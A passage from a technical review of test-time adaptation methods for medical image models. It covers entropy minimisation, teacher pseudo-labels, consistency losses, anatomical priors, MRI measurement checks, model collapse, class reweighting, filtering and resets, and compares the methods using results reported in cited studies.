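where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. The true label appears nowhere in this formula. If a prediction moves from (0.85, 0.15) to (0.95, 0.05), its entropy falls from 0.42 to 0.20 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), whether or not the first class is correct. A loss that used the true label would distinguish the two cases. The usual choice, −ln p(true class), would fall from 0.16 to 0.05 if the first class were correct and rise from 1.90 to 3.00 if it were wrong.

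With two classes, the direction of the update is easy to work out. Let p be the probability of the first class and a = ln(p/(1 − p)) the network's raw score in its favour. Then

∂H/∂a = −a p(1 − p)

If entropy minimisation could change each raw score separately, every step would move the score further from zero, towards the class already ahead. A prediction of exactly 50:50 would not move, and the push would be strongest at about 82:18. Entropy minimisation therefore reinforces a model's existing predictions and does little for the least certain cases.

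Tent depends on confident predictions being correct more often than uncertain ones. This was true of the corrupted photographs on which Wang and colleagues tested it. On one large benchmark, Tent cut the error rate to 44.0 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for replacing the statistics alone. But changes in entropy were only weakly related to changes in the labelled loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22 over 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent.

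A model can trivially minimise the entropy of a single prediction by giving all the probability to the leading class. Tent tries to avoid this by using the same scales and shifts for the whole batch, but the model can still minimise entropy across a batch by collapsing, which means giving nearly every image the same answer. In segmentation, each pixel has its own prediction, so a single image can serve as a batch.

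Weihsbach and colleagues took a network trained to outline abdominal organs on CT and used Tent to adapt it to MRI. Mean Dice rose from 0.048 to 0.496, but HD95 worsened from 98.7 to 187.9 millimetres because false patches appeared far from the organs. Staff who monitored only entropy would not have seen these patches.

### Pseudo-labels from a teacher

A method can use the model's own predictions as training labels instead of minimising entropy. It usually keeps only predictions above a confidence threshold. If a prediction of (0.85, 0.15) passes the threshold, the first class becomes its pseudo-label, and training moves the prediction towards (1, 0). Entropy minimisation moves it in the same direction, so both methods make the prediction worse if the second class is the true one.

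A teacher model makes the pseudo-labels steadier. The method keeps two copies of the network. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's:

θ_teacher ← αθ_teacher + (1 − α)θ_student

With α = 0.99, the teacher moves 1 per cent of the way towards the student at each step. If the student changed once and then stayed still, the teacher would need about 69 steps to cover half the distance. One odd scan therefore has little effect on later pseudo-labels. However, the teacher starts as a copy of the original model and makes the same mistakes. Averaging removes noise but adds no information about the correct answer. It also requires storing a second network and running a second prediction for each image.

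Wu and colleagues use a teacher to adapt SAM, which outputs both an outline and an estimate of the outline's overlap with the true object. The method updates the student to raise this estimate and to agree with the teacher at two image resolutions, with more weight on cases where the estimate is high. The paper's formula for agreement with the teacher appears to contain a slip, because it minimises the overlap between student and teacher. An implementation should minimise one minus the overlap instead.

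The update keeps SAM's original image-encoder weights fixed and trains small matrices added beside them, a technique called low-rank adaptation. It also trains the brightness curves and the part of SAM that reads the user's prompt. The part that produces the outline and the quality estimate stays frozen, to help prevent the estimate from rising without a real improvement. This protection is only partial, because the encoder can still learn to produce features that lead to a high estimate for a poor outline.

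The method also needs a prompt for every image. Wu and colleagues tested it with a box around each target, so a person or another model has to find the lesion first.

### Agreement between distorted copies of a scan

If a network outlines a kidney correctly, rotating the scan should rotate the outline and change nothing else. DG-TTA, the method that Weihsbach and colleagues propose, uses this as its signal. For each scan, it works as follows:

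1. Make two copies of the scan and apply a different random geometric distortion to each.
2. Run the network on both copies.
3. Undo the distortions so that the two predictions line up, and ignore the borders that the distortions introduced.
4. Measure the disagreement between the predictions, and update the weights to reduce it.

For one organ, with predicted probabilities a and b at each point of the two aligned copies, the loss is

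ℓ = 1 − 2Σab / (Σa^d + Σb^d)

The exponent d determines whether the model can lower the loss simply by becoming more confident. Suppose both copies give a point a probability of 0.6. With d = 1, the loss is 1 − 0.72/1.2 = 0.4, and it falls to 0.1 if both probabilities rise to 0.9. With d = 2, the loss is zero in both cases because the predictions agree, so Weihsbach and colleagues use d = 2.

The two outlines can agree and both be wrong. If the network misses the spleen in both copies, the two empty outlines match, and the small constant that prevents division by zero in the formula makes the loss zero. The method works only to the extent that distorting the scan changes incorrect outlines but not correct ones.

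DG-TTA may change all the network's weights, but it takes only 12 small steps for each scan. Each step combines 16 randomly chosen blocks of the scan so that the network doesn't adapt to just one region. Processing a scan with three networks and combining their outputs takes 5.2 minutes. DG-TTA adapted several CT-trained versions of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system, to abdominal MRI, which is a much larger change than a new scanner vendor.

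| Training on CT | Dice before | Dice after | HD95 before (mm) | HD95 after (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nnU-Net | 0.320 | 0.609 | 104.4 | 97.6 |
| nnU-Net with batch normalisation | 0.048 | 0.688 | 98.7 | 55.8 |
| nnU-Net with random contrast changes | 0.763 | 0.774 | 27.9 | 37.1 |
| The same, with inputs that describe local structure | 0.786 | 0.782 | 17.9 | 17.2 |

Adaptation substantially improved the networks that had failed on MRI, but it made little difference to those trained to handle changes in contrast. Training a network for these changes before use helped more than adapting one that lacked this training.

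In DG-TTA's network with batch normalisation, updating all the weights gave a Dice of 0.688, compared with 0.655 for updating only the first half of the network (the encoder) and 0.566 for updating only the normalisation layers. When Wang and colleagues updated every weight using entropy as the signal, however, the model never improved on the original. The two methods differ in the amount of training as well as the signal, and DG-TTA's few small steps limit how far the weights can move. A site therefore cannot assume that the best choice of weights to update in one method will suit another.

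Weihsbach and colleagues chose 12 adaptation steps by trial. With more steps, results improved further on some scans and got worse on others. They had no way to identify the right stopping point without a reference outline.

### Size and shape priors

Knowledge of anatomy can rule out some predictions that score well on entropy or consistency. *AdaMI*, which Weihsbach and colleagues also tested, combines entropy minimisation with a prior on the share of the scan that each organ should fill. Its forerunner, *Source-Relaxed Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation* (2020), added such a prior to prevent trivial solutions. For example, a model could confidently label the whole scan as background, but the predicted organ sizes would then be too small.

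The penalty can take several forms. *ADVENT* (2018), which adapts segmentation models with access to source data, uses a one-sided version:

penalty = Σ max(0, μq_c − r_c)

Here q_c is the share of class c in the source labels, r_c is its predicted share in the new image, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that loosens the constraint. If the spleen fills 0.5 per cent of a source scan on average and μ is 0.5, the penalty applies only when the predicted spleen fills less than 0.25 per cent of the new scan.

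Now suppose surgeons have removed the patient's spleen. The correct share is zero, which gives a penalty of 0.0025. The update can lower this penalty only by labelling some other tissue as spleen. For patients with an enlarged spleen, a two-sided penalty would also shrink a correct outline towards the average. Accurate measurement may matter most for these patients.

The prior can fail even when the anatomy is normal. If a new protocol scans half the length of the body but still includes the whole liver, the liver's share of the image doubles. *Source-Relaxed Domain Adaptation* lists differences in field of view as a problem for future work. Weihsbach and colleagues point out that the problem also arises within a single scan if the network processes it in blocks, because one block may contain a whole kidney and the next none. When they tested AdaMI using average shares from the CT training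 set, it still raised the standard network's Dice from 0.320 to 0.628, the highest score of the four existing methods they tested.

The source of the prior affects how well a published result predicts performance on unlabelled scans. A method of this kind in *Source-free unsupervised domain adaptation for cross-modality abdominal multi-organ segmentation* (2021) reached an average Dice of 0.868 and outperformed Tent, but its organ shares came from the true target labels. A hospital without labels would have to estimate those shares.

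Shape priors have the same weakness. Karani and colleagues assume that the new scans contain structures similar to those in the source data, whether healthy or abnormal. Their autoencoder turns implausible outlines into plausible ones, but these can drift away from the patient's anatomy when nothing ties them to the image. On the Caltech brains, the original outlines had a Dice of 0.753. Passing them through the autoencoder once lowered this to 0.706, ten times to 0.633 and a hundred times to 0.529. The risk is particularly high for patients who have lost part of an organ to surgery, because the most plausible outline is then wrong.

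### MRI reconstruction has a physical check

The signals described so far come from the model's own behaviour or from other patients. Reconstruction, the step that turns an MRI scanner's raw data into an image, has a better one. The scanner records the strengths of many waves that together make up the image, known as k-space measurements. To save time, it skips some of them, and a network fills in what is missing. In symbols,

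y = Ax + noise

where x is the true image, y is the set of measurements, and A is the known process by which the scanner turns one into the other. If f is the network and A†y is a rough first image, the method can check the network's output against the measurements:

loss = ‖y − A f(A†y)‖₁ / ‖y‖₁

This loss uses no reference image and instead compares the output with the patient's measurements. If the network produces a bright spot that is inconsistent with those measurements, the loss goes up.

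In *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022) added this loss to a network's original training, then minimised it again for every new slice. They compared the results with fully sampled images using SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical.

| Change from training to use | No adaptation | Adapted | Trained on target data and adapted | Minutes per slice |
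|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee to brain | 0.8521 | 0.9225 | 0.9234 | 10.1 |
| Knees from one hospital to another | 0.6830 | 0.7226 | 0.7268 | 1.2 |
| One type of brain contrast to another | 0.8506 | 0.9067 | 0.9086 | 1.6 |
| Fourfold to twofold acceleration | 0.8385 | 0.9176 | 0.9192 | 3.6 |

By the team's metric, adaptation closed 87 to 99 per cent of the gap between training on the wrong data and training on the right data. The method also has a stopping rule, which DG-TTA lacks. It sets aside some of the measurements, adapts to the rest, and stops when the error on the set-aside measurements begins to rise.

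The original training has to include the measurement loss. Without it, adaptation lowered the score on the second hospital's knee scans from 0.6830 to 0.6130. A site therefore cannot count on the method working with a network that was trained without this loss.

A simple case shows why the physical signal is better than entropy. Suppose a denoiser multiplies its input by a factor α, and the signal has a variance of 1 in each direction. With noise of variance s², the true average error in each direction is

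(1 − α)² + α²s²

which is smallest at α = 1/(1 + s²). If the training noise had a variance of 0.25, the best factor was 0.8. On a noisier scanner with a variance of 1, the best factor is 0.5, and changing to it cuts the error from 0.68 to 0.50. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues construct a loss that needs only the noisy input and whose average differs from the true error only by a constant. Minimising it therefore finds the best α. It works because the true signal occupies only some directions, so the noise level can be read from the others. The team stresses that this particular loss suits a change in noise and would not work for other changes.

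The check is limited because the skipped measurements leave part of the image undetermined. With a single receiver coil, adding or removing a structure made up only of unmeasured waves does not change the loss. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) illustrates the danger by using a generative model trained on brains to reconstruct knees from single-coil scans. The fine details varied substantially between repeated samples, and the paper attributes them largely to the model rather than the measurements.

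Later work on reconstruction has tried to make adaptation faster and to change less of the model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *D2SA*, argue that adapting to one slice at a time is slow, while adapting to many together can smooth away detail. Their method first adapts to several slices from one patient, then refines individual slices with most of the network's layers frozen. *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) adjusts fewer than 100 numbers. It also weights the measurements against the generative model using a statistical estimate of the reconstruction error that needs no reference image.

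None of this applies directly to diagnosis or segmentation. Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues point out that a reconstruction method receives a measurement of the image it must produce, while a classifier receives no information about the label.

### Check that the network has the parts the method changes

Replacing the stored normalisation statistics only affects networks that use batch normalisation, which stores them. Instance normalisation, a common alternative in medical segmentation, computes the statistics afresh from each image, so there are none to replace and the output is unchanged. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, does not store them either.

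Such layers may still have scales and shifts, which entropy minimisation could in principle update. But software that looks only for batch normalisation layers will find nothing to change and may finish without an error message. Tools that speed up a network can also merge its normalisation layers into neighbouring ones. A site can detect both problems by comparing the weights and outputs before and after a test update.

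Replacing a model's normalisation layers to suit the adaptation method may make the starting model worse. Weihsbach and colleagues had to train a separate nnU-Net with batch normalisation to test Tent. Before adaptation, this network scored 0.048 on MRI, while the standard network scored 0.320. Tent raised the score to 0.496, a gain of 0.448 over its own starting point but only 0.176 over the network a hospital would probably have used.

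Tent also requires a network that outputs probabilities and gives access to its gradients, which show how each weight affects the entropy. A commercial product that returns only a score or a finished outline provides neither, so its users cannot update the network. They can still change the scans they send or correct the scores they receive.

The table lists what each option assumes and what a site could look for, without labels, when the assumption fails.

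| Option | Assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency replacement | The scanner mainly affects broad brightness patterns | Large lesions fade, or edges move |
| Brightness curve | Equal brightness means the same thing throughout the scan | Neighbouring tissues become the same grey |
| Generative translation | The generator has learned every structure that matters | A structure appears in only one of the two images |
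| New normalisation statistics | The batch has the same mix of patients as the source | A patient's result changes with the other scans in the batch |
| Scales and shifts, driven by entropy | Confident predictions are usually correct | Confidence rises while one class takes over or stray patches appear |
| Pseudo-labels from a teacher | The teacher is usually correct | Student and teacher agree on an outline that does not fit the image |
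| Consistency under distortion | Errors change when the scan is distorted | An organ is missing from every copy |
| Size or shape prior | The patient resembles the source patients | An outline appears where an organ has been removed, or sizes move towards the average |
| Agreement with MRI measurements | The raw data and the scanner's measurement process are known | Error rises on set-aside measurements, or repeated reconstructions differ |

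## Limit how errors build up over a series of updates

Patients are scanned one after another, so an adapting model can carry an error from one update into the next. Episodic adaptation prevents this by resetting the model to its original state after each case. Continual adaptation keeps the changes, so the model can learn more about a new scanner as scans arrive, but each update also builds on any earlier mistakes.

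Experiments since 2020 have shown that entropy minimisation needs limits on its updates and that, in the worst case, the model collapses without them. Wang and colleagues, who introduced Tent, believed in 2020 that entropy minimisation needed no such limits. They noted that methods using other unlabelled signals did need them, because too much progress on a stand-in task could harm the real one.

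### How a model collapses

Nielen and colleagues explain collapse by dividing a classifier into two parts. One part turns each image into a set of features, which amounts to a position in a feature space. The other draws a boundary through that space and assigns a class to each side. After training, the source images of each class form their own cluster, mostly clear of the boundary. Collapse then develops as follows:

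1. A new scanner or stain shifts the images in feature space, and some tumour images cross the boundary into the region for normal tissue.
2. The boundary stays where it was, so the model predicts "normal" too often.
3. Entropy minimisation pushes each image away from the boundary, deeper into the region where it already lies. Tent changes only scales and shifts, so the boundary itself never moves.
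4. All images share those scales and shifts. The larger group therefore dominates the update and pulls nearby images along, including tumour images that were still on the correct side.
5. The next update starts from predictions that are more lopsided than before.

The breast tissue experiment described earlier used Camelyon, a collection of 455,954 patches from five hospitals. The team trained a network on hospital 2 and adapted it separately to hospitals 4 and 5 by entropy minimisation.

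| New hospital | Patches that are normal | Predicted normal before adaptation | Predicted normal after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

At hospital 4, the predictions moved towards the true shares, but at hospital 5, the adapted model missed every tumour. The original model was already failing at hospital 5, where it had found at most 30 per cent of the tumour patches even if all its tumour predictions were correct.

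The same thing happened with everyday photographs with artificial fog added. The model labelled 25.5 per cent of them as geysers before adaptation and 99.3 per cent afterwards, although only 0.2 per cent were geysers.

A simplified model shows how the imbalance feeds itself. Suppose the update can change only one number, a shift b that the model adds to every image's raw score, and a score above zero means tumour. Initially, 85 per cent of images score −1.5 and 15 per cent score +1.5. Using the entropy gradient from the discussion of Tent, an image with score a and tumour probability p pushes b by

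a p(1 − p)

This is −0.224 for each image on the normal side and +0.224 for each one on the tumour side. The average push is

0.15 × 0.224 − 0.85 × 0.224 = −0.157

With a step size of 1, the first update lowers every score by 0.157. After 11 updates, the scores that started at +1.5 have also fallen below zero, and the model labels every image normal.

This simplified model would also collapse from the 63:37 split at hospital 4, but more slowly. The real network did not collapse, because its many scales and shifts can separate the clusters as well as move all the scores together.

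### Why the first updates often help

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested whether entropy minimisation improves a model by reinforcing its correct predictions. They adapted a classifier to noisy photographs and measured its accuracy on a separate set. Adapting to all the images raised accuracy by 12.38 percentage points. When they left out every image the model had initially classified correctly, accuracy still rose by 10.50 points, which suggests that the improvement does not depend mainly on reinforcing correct predictions.

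Their explanation is that the updates tighten clusters of images. Images of the same class tend to lie near one another, even when the model misclassifies some of them, so tightening a cluster can move a misclassified image across the decision boundary to the correct side. Early in adaptation, the clusters stay close to the positions of the training images, and accuracy rises. With many more updates, they keep tightening but drift away from those positions, so the fixed boundary no longer separates them well and accuracy falls.

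Press and colleagues followed this process for up to 50,000 updates. The clusters became tighter in more than 98 per cent of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. In the declining phase, greater drift from the training images went with a larger loss of accuracy (correlation −0.79). The number of updates before the decline varied between datasets, so a limit that works for one scanner may be too high for another. Hospitals usually lack the training-data features needed to measure drift directly, but a developer could supply the average position of each class.

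In Nielen and colleagues' account, the damage can begin before the first update. If images from the new scanner already cause the model to merge two classes, updates that tighten the merged cluster make the error worse from the start. Even a few updates may therefore be unsafe if the original model's predictions are already lopsided.

### Give each predicted class equal weight

Nielen and colleagues propose a correction that stops the larger predicted class from dominating the update. Let P(k) be the share of images that the model assigns to class k, K the number of classes, and ŷ(x) the predicted class of image x. The probability of drawing x from the new hospital's images is

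p(x) = P(ŷ(x)) × p(x given ŷ(x))

The correction replaces the first factor, which may be biased, with an equal share of 1/K:

p*(x) = p(x) / (K P(ŷ(x)))

The site cannot draw images from this balanced distribution, but it can get the same average by weighting each real image by p*(x)/p(x), which is 1/(K P(ŷ(x))). The method then minimises the weighted average of the images' entropies.

With two classes and an 85:15 split, an image predicted to be normal gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59, and one predicted to be tumour gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. Each group then has half the total weight, so in the simplified model the two pushes cancel and b stays at zero.

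The method estimates P(k) with a running average. It starts at 1/K, and each new batch contributes 10 per cent of the updated value. Without the running average, a batch of one image would give its predicted class a share of 100 per cent. Every image would then have the same weight, and the method would behave like Tent.

Nielen and colleagues compared the reweighting with Tent and three other methods. SAR excludes uncertain images from the update and looks for weights at which entropy is stable. ROID averages the adapted weights with the original ones. DeYO filters images by entropy and by how much the prediction changes when the shapes in the image are destroyed. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, so a collapsed two-class model scores 50 per cent.

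| Method | Tumour tissue, four cancers | Mammograms | Camelyon | Brain tumour MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 86.6 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 42.9 |
| Tent | 88.5 | 58.8 | 87.9 | 44.3 |
| SAR | 86.6 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 44.2 |
| ROID | 87.2 | 56.6 | 94.8 | 44.4 |
| DeYO | 76.1 | 60.9 | 92.7 | – |
| Reweighting | 89.9 | 62.7 | 96.5 | 44.0 |

These figures are for a convolutional network. With a vision transformer, the reweighting gained 2.6 points on average and ROID gained 2.3. The reweighting did little for the MRI model, which chose among three classes and was not much better than chance to begin with.

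Tent's average accuracy on Camelyon hides collapse because it combines hospital pairs that improved with a substantial fraction that fell to about 50 per cent. The reweighted model did not collapse on any pair. Averages over time can also hide collapse. If a model is 95 per cent accurate on 10,000 images and then 50 per cent accurate on the next 1,000, its running accuracy is still 91 per cent. Nielen and colleagues therefore tested each model's final state on images they had not used for adaptation.

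The results were less favourable when measured by AUROC. On Camelyon, Tent lowered AUROC from 97.0 to 93.9 per cent while slightly raising balanced accuracy. The reweighting raised AUROC to 98.8 per cent, but its average gain across the four collections was only 0.2 points. On the tissue from four cancers, the reweighting raised balanced accuracy by 3.3 points but lowered AUROC by 0.2. Much of the benefit came from correcting the balance between the predicted classes, not from ranking the images better. A new threshold or score alignment might have achieved some of this without changing the network, but the comparison included only entropy-based methods.

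### The correction may not suit screening

About half the Camelyon patches contain tumour, so giving the two classes equal weight roughly matches the data. In screening, though, almost everyone is healthy. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have the disease, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of healthy patients. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 9 who are ill and 99 who are healthy. The reweighting gives half the total weight to these 108 patients, 92 per cent of whom are healthy, and makes the model more confident that they are ill.

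It can also make the model flag more people. If the flagged patients score +1 and the rest score −4, their pushes on b are +0.197 and −0.071. Tent's average push is

0.108 × 0.197 − 0.892 × 0.071 = −0.042

With equal weights for the two groups, it becomes

0.5 × 0.197 − 0.5 × 0.071 = +0.063

Tent would lower the scores, making missed disease more likely, while the reweighting would raise them, making false alarms more likely. Replacing the equal target shares with the site's known prevalence might help, but Nielen and colleagues do not report testing the method at screening prevalence.

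They acknowledge that uneven classes can spoil the running estimate. In one test on corrupted photographs, images were grouped so that a single class dominated each batch. With the transformer, the reweighting reached 42.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.0 for Tent and 39.8 without adaptation. A slower running average, with each batch contributing 1 per cent, raised this to 56.2. But the classes in that test were equally common overall. In screening, one class is always rare, so a slower average would not solve the problem.

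### Batches from several scanners

Mixing scans from different vendors in one batch can undo the benefit of replacing the normalisation statistics. In the earlier example, a pixel of 120 on the old scanner and a pixel of 160 on the new one both became 1.0 when each was normalised with its own scanner's statistics.

A batch with equal numbers of scans from each scanner has a mean of 115 and a standard deviation of 29.6, so the same two pixels become 0.17 and 1.52. The adapted model therefore treats identical tissue differently, and adaptation has introduced an error for patients scanned on the old scanner.

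Mixed batches are common. *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation via Multi-View Co-Training* points out that a hospital with several scanners cannot guarantee that each batch comes from one type of scanner. One of its breast MRI collections, ISPY1, came from a single centre but includes scans from GE, Siemens and Philips machines.

Networks that do not use batch statistics can still lose accuracy when they adapt to mixed scans, because all the scans affect the same scales and shifts. When Nielen and colleagues used Tent to adapt their transformer to one type of image corruption at a time, it reached 51.9 per cent accuracy. When they mixed 15 types, accuracy fell to 33.1 per cent, below the original model's 39.8 per cent. A site can reduce this problem by using image headers to sort scans and keeping a separate adapted copy for each scanner and software version, though each copy then has fewer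 scans to adapt to.

### The order in which scans arrive

Huang trained a heart segmentation model on Siemens scans, then adapted it to Philips, GE and Canon scans in that order, without resets. The table gives mean Dice scores. CoTTA is a continual method that learns from a slowly changing teacher model and randomly restores a few weights to their original values.

| Method | Philips | GE | Canon |
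|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.791 | 0.751 | 0.727 |
| Tent | 0.732 | 0.742 | 0.761 |
| SAR | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.761 |
| CoTTA | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.640 |

CoTTA scored close to the original model at first but ended 0.087 below it, as expected if errors accumulate. Tent and SAR showed the opposite pattern, beating the original model only on Canon, the last vendor. Huang reports only one order, so its results cannot separate the effect of a vendor's position from the effect of its scanners. Repeating the series in several orders would help separate the two.

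A model may also forget, doing worse on scans from the original scanner after adapting to a new one, which matters if the hospital still uses both. To test for this, researchers run the series again and compare the rounds. On prostate MRI from three sites, *A3-TTA* (2026) reports that Tent scored lower in the second round, while SAR and CoTTA stayed roughly stable. The paper's own method reached an average Dice of about 0.836 over the three sites in the first round, compared with 0.811 when it adapted to each site separately. Carrying changes over from one site to the next can therefore help when the sites have something in common.

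How stable a method appears depends on how long it is tested. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), three methods, including Tent, ran without a reset for 256 batches of small corrupted photographs, and none collapsed. A hospital that scans 40 patients a day and updates after each one would make more than 256 updates in a week.

### Filter the images

EATA, a widely used extension of Tent, skips images with high entropy. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that EATA's developers found that adapting to such images can reduce accuracy. With two classes, entropy can be at most 0.69 nats. If a site set the limit at half of that, the model would update only on images where it assigned one class a probability above about 0.89.

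EATA also discourages forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss:

Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

Here θ_i⁰ is the original value of parameter i, θ_i is its current value, and F_i estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on that parameter, so parameters with a larger F_i stay closer to their original values.

Researchers disagree about why filtering works. SAR was designed on the premise that collapse comes from a few images that cause very large updates, and it uses entropy to identify them. To test this premise, Nielen and colleagues ranked images by the size of the first update each would cause, then adapted the model separately to different parts of the ranking. Results were about the same for every part, both where adaptation normally succeeded and where it failed. They conclude that large updates are a symptom of collapse. In their view, filtering helps because uncertain images lie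 near the boundary, where many of the misplaced images are.

A filter based on entropy cannot remove confident mistakes. If a new stain moves tumour images deep into the region the model classifies as normal, those images pass the filter and strengthen the error. The choice of limit also matters. In *RDumb* (2023), EATA's accuracy fell almost to chance at the loosest limit tested.

Another kind of filter controls when the model updates. In *Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to surgical video only on frames where it was uncertain, reasoning that confident frames need no update. The method also used the previous frame's prediction as a guide. Its mean Dice was 0.8879, compared with 0.8881 for Tent, which updated on every frame. A simpler method that minimised entropy on the same 24.2 per cent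 of frames scored practically the same.

On fully held-out video sequences, the original model did better than the adapted one in 10 of 12 conditions. But in severe low light, adaptation raised Dice from 0.325 to 0.808. Jiang and colleagues note that uncertainty does not directly show whether an update will improve the result.

### Look for stable weights and stay near the original ones

SAR combines filtering with a search for weights at which small changes have little effect on entropy. In symbols, it minimises the worst entropy within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

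min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of H(θ + ε)

For each batch, SAR first finds the small change to the weights that raises entropy most. It then calculates the update at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones. This makes a noisy batch less likely to push the model into a state from which the next batch pushes it further. SAR also resets the model when it detects collapse, a type of safeguard that *COME* (2024) calls model recovery.

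The extra calculation made SAR about 40 per cent slower than Tent on Camelyon. SAR prevented damage in Nielen and colleagues' tests, but its accuracy on three of the four medical collections was identical to the original model's, and preventing damage has little value if the model hardly adapts. On corrupted photographs, SAR gained an average of 5.8 points with one network and 15.3 with another, so its settings may suit larger changes than those between hospitals.

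Averaging with the original weights limits drift more directly. After each update, the method moves the model a little way back:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ⁰

Suppose every update pushes a weight by the same amount d. Without averaging, the weight is 1,000d from its original value after 1,000 updates. With α = 0.99, the distance levels off at

αd/(1 − α) = 99d

The limit restricts useful changes as well as harmful ones, and 99d may still be enough to make a model collapse. Averaging also gradually erases the influence of a single odd scan.

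ROID, which uses such averaging, scored 94.8 per cent on Camelyon but lowered accuracy on mammograms from 59.4 to 56.6 per cent. When it received photographs from 1,000 classes one at a time, its accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, which is chance. ROID also gives more weight to images whose predictions differ from its usual predictions, so these results do not isolate the effect of averaging.

### Reset at intervals

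Returning the whole model to its original weights removes all accumulated errors, provided the site has kept an unchanged copy. *RDumb* proposes doing this at fixed intervals. Press and colleagues reset the model every 1,000 updates, which would be every 25 days at a site that runs 40 scans a day and updates once per scan. The method avoided the collapse seen with EATA at the loosest filter setting. It works because the model adapts quickly again after each reset.

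*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes periodic resets because accuracy drops sharply just after each one and no single interval suits every case. In a hospital, patients scanned just after a reset could receive worse results than those scanned just before it. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) tested resets after each type of corruption and after each full cycle of types, and reports that its own continual adaptation method did better than either.

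*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) instead resets the model when the entropy or distribution of its predictions drifts too far. On nine series of a million artificially corrupted photographs each, accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than with resets at fixed intervals. In a hospital, a change in the mix of patients could also shift the predictions and cause an unnecessary reset.

### Adapt to one scan at a time

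Episodic methods reset after every patient, so errors cannot build up, but each update uses only one scan. The choice of normalisation statistics then matters a great deal. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt*, by Dong, Konz and colleagues, tested this on spinal cord MRI, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The original model's mean Dice was 0.640 with the stored source statistics, 0.688 with the test image's own statistics, and 0.710 with an equal mixture of the two. Adding Tent changed none of these averages by more than 0.003.

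The best choice varied between sites. At one spinal cord site, the source statistics gave 0.729 and the scan's own gave 0.658. At another, the figures were 0.340 and 0.473. InTEnt therefore combines several choices:

1. Make six sets of statistics, ranging from entirely source to entirely the new image in equal steps.
2. Run the network once with each set, without changing any weights.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction separately for the object and the background, so that a large, easy background does not dominate.
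4. Average the six predictions, with more weight on those with lower entropy.

This took about 0.06 seconds per image and reached a mean Dice of 0.716. That is 0.029 above the best existing methods in the comparison but only 0.006 above the fixed equal mixture, so a site could get most of the gain with one fixed setting.

Multi-view co-training, or MuVi, updates the weights instead. It runs a breast tumour model on a 3D scan from three directions and combines the confident parts of the predictions into one pseudo-label. It then trains the model, in one pass through the scan, to match this label and give consistent results from all three directions. The method keeps the source means and variances and restores the original weights before the next patient. The evaluation covered 30 patients from each of two collections.

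| Method | Dice, TCGA-BRCA | Dice, ISPY1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.625 | 0.659 |
| Scan's own statistics | 0.519 | 0.628 |
| Tent | 0.519 | 0.628 |
| InTEnt | 0.623 | 0.661 |
| MuVi | 0.681 | 0.659 |

Tent scored the same as replacing the statistics alone, so replacing the statistics caused the harm and the entropy update made no visible difference. When MuVi also used the scan's own statistics, its score on TCGA-BRCA fell to 0.381. With the source statistics, MuVi helped on one collection. On the other, it left Dice unchanged but reduced the largest boundary errors. In a network with instance normalisation, MuVi raised Dice on ISPY1 by 4.37 points.

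Training the original model on cube-shaped blocks instead of the default flattened ones had a larger effect on ISPY1, raising Dice from 0.543 to 0.659.

Resetting the model between patients prevents a bad update from affecting the next patient, but doesn't help the patient whose scan caused it. Qian, Lu and Zhang (2024), in *Adaptive wavelet‐VNet for single‐sample test time adaptation in medical image segmentation*, observed that adapting with an unsupervised loss improved some scans and not others. They therefore combined three signals to adapt to single MRI scans: entropy, organ size and a network that corrects implausible outlines. Mean Dice was 11.67 points higher than without adaptation on livers and 15.27 points higher on prostates, though the source models had only 15 and 22 training scans, which left much room for improvement.

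### One patient's result can depend on who came before

Under continual adaptation, the same scan can receive different results on different days. In the simplified model with a single shift b, a patient with a raw score of −0.10 is just below the threshold of zero, so the original model does not flag them. If the previous patient scored +2, updating on that patient's scan raises b by 0.21 and the score becomes +0.11, so the model flags the current patient. If the previous patient scored −2, the score becomes −0.31. The step size of 1 exaggerates the effect of a single update, but many small updates can add up to the same shift.

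A radiologist who later reruns the model on the same scan may get a different result, and can reproduce the first one only if the site saved the model's state at that moment. Continual adaptation also creates a security risk, since someone who can submit deliberately crafted images could influence later patients' results.

Results can still depend on earlier images when the network's weights are frozen. The method in *Each Test Image Deserves A Specific Prompt*, by Chen, Pan and colleagues, leaves the network unchanged and trains a small set of multipliers for the broad brightness patterns of each image. To save time, it starts from the multipliers of 16 similar images, chosen from a memory of the last 40. It also normalises with a mixture of the image's own statistics and the source statistics, giving the source statistics more weight for images later in the queue. The same image can therefore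 get a different outline if it comes first than if it comes five-hundredth. *Multi-Scale Global-Instance Prompt Tuning for Continual Test-time Adaptation in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that errors also accumulate in this memory over repeated rounds.

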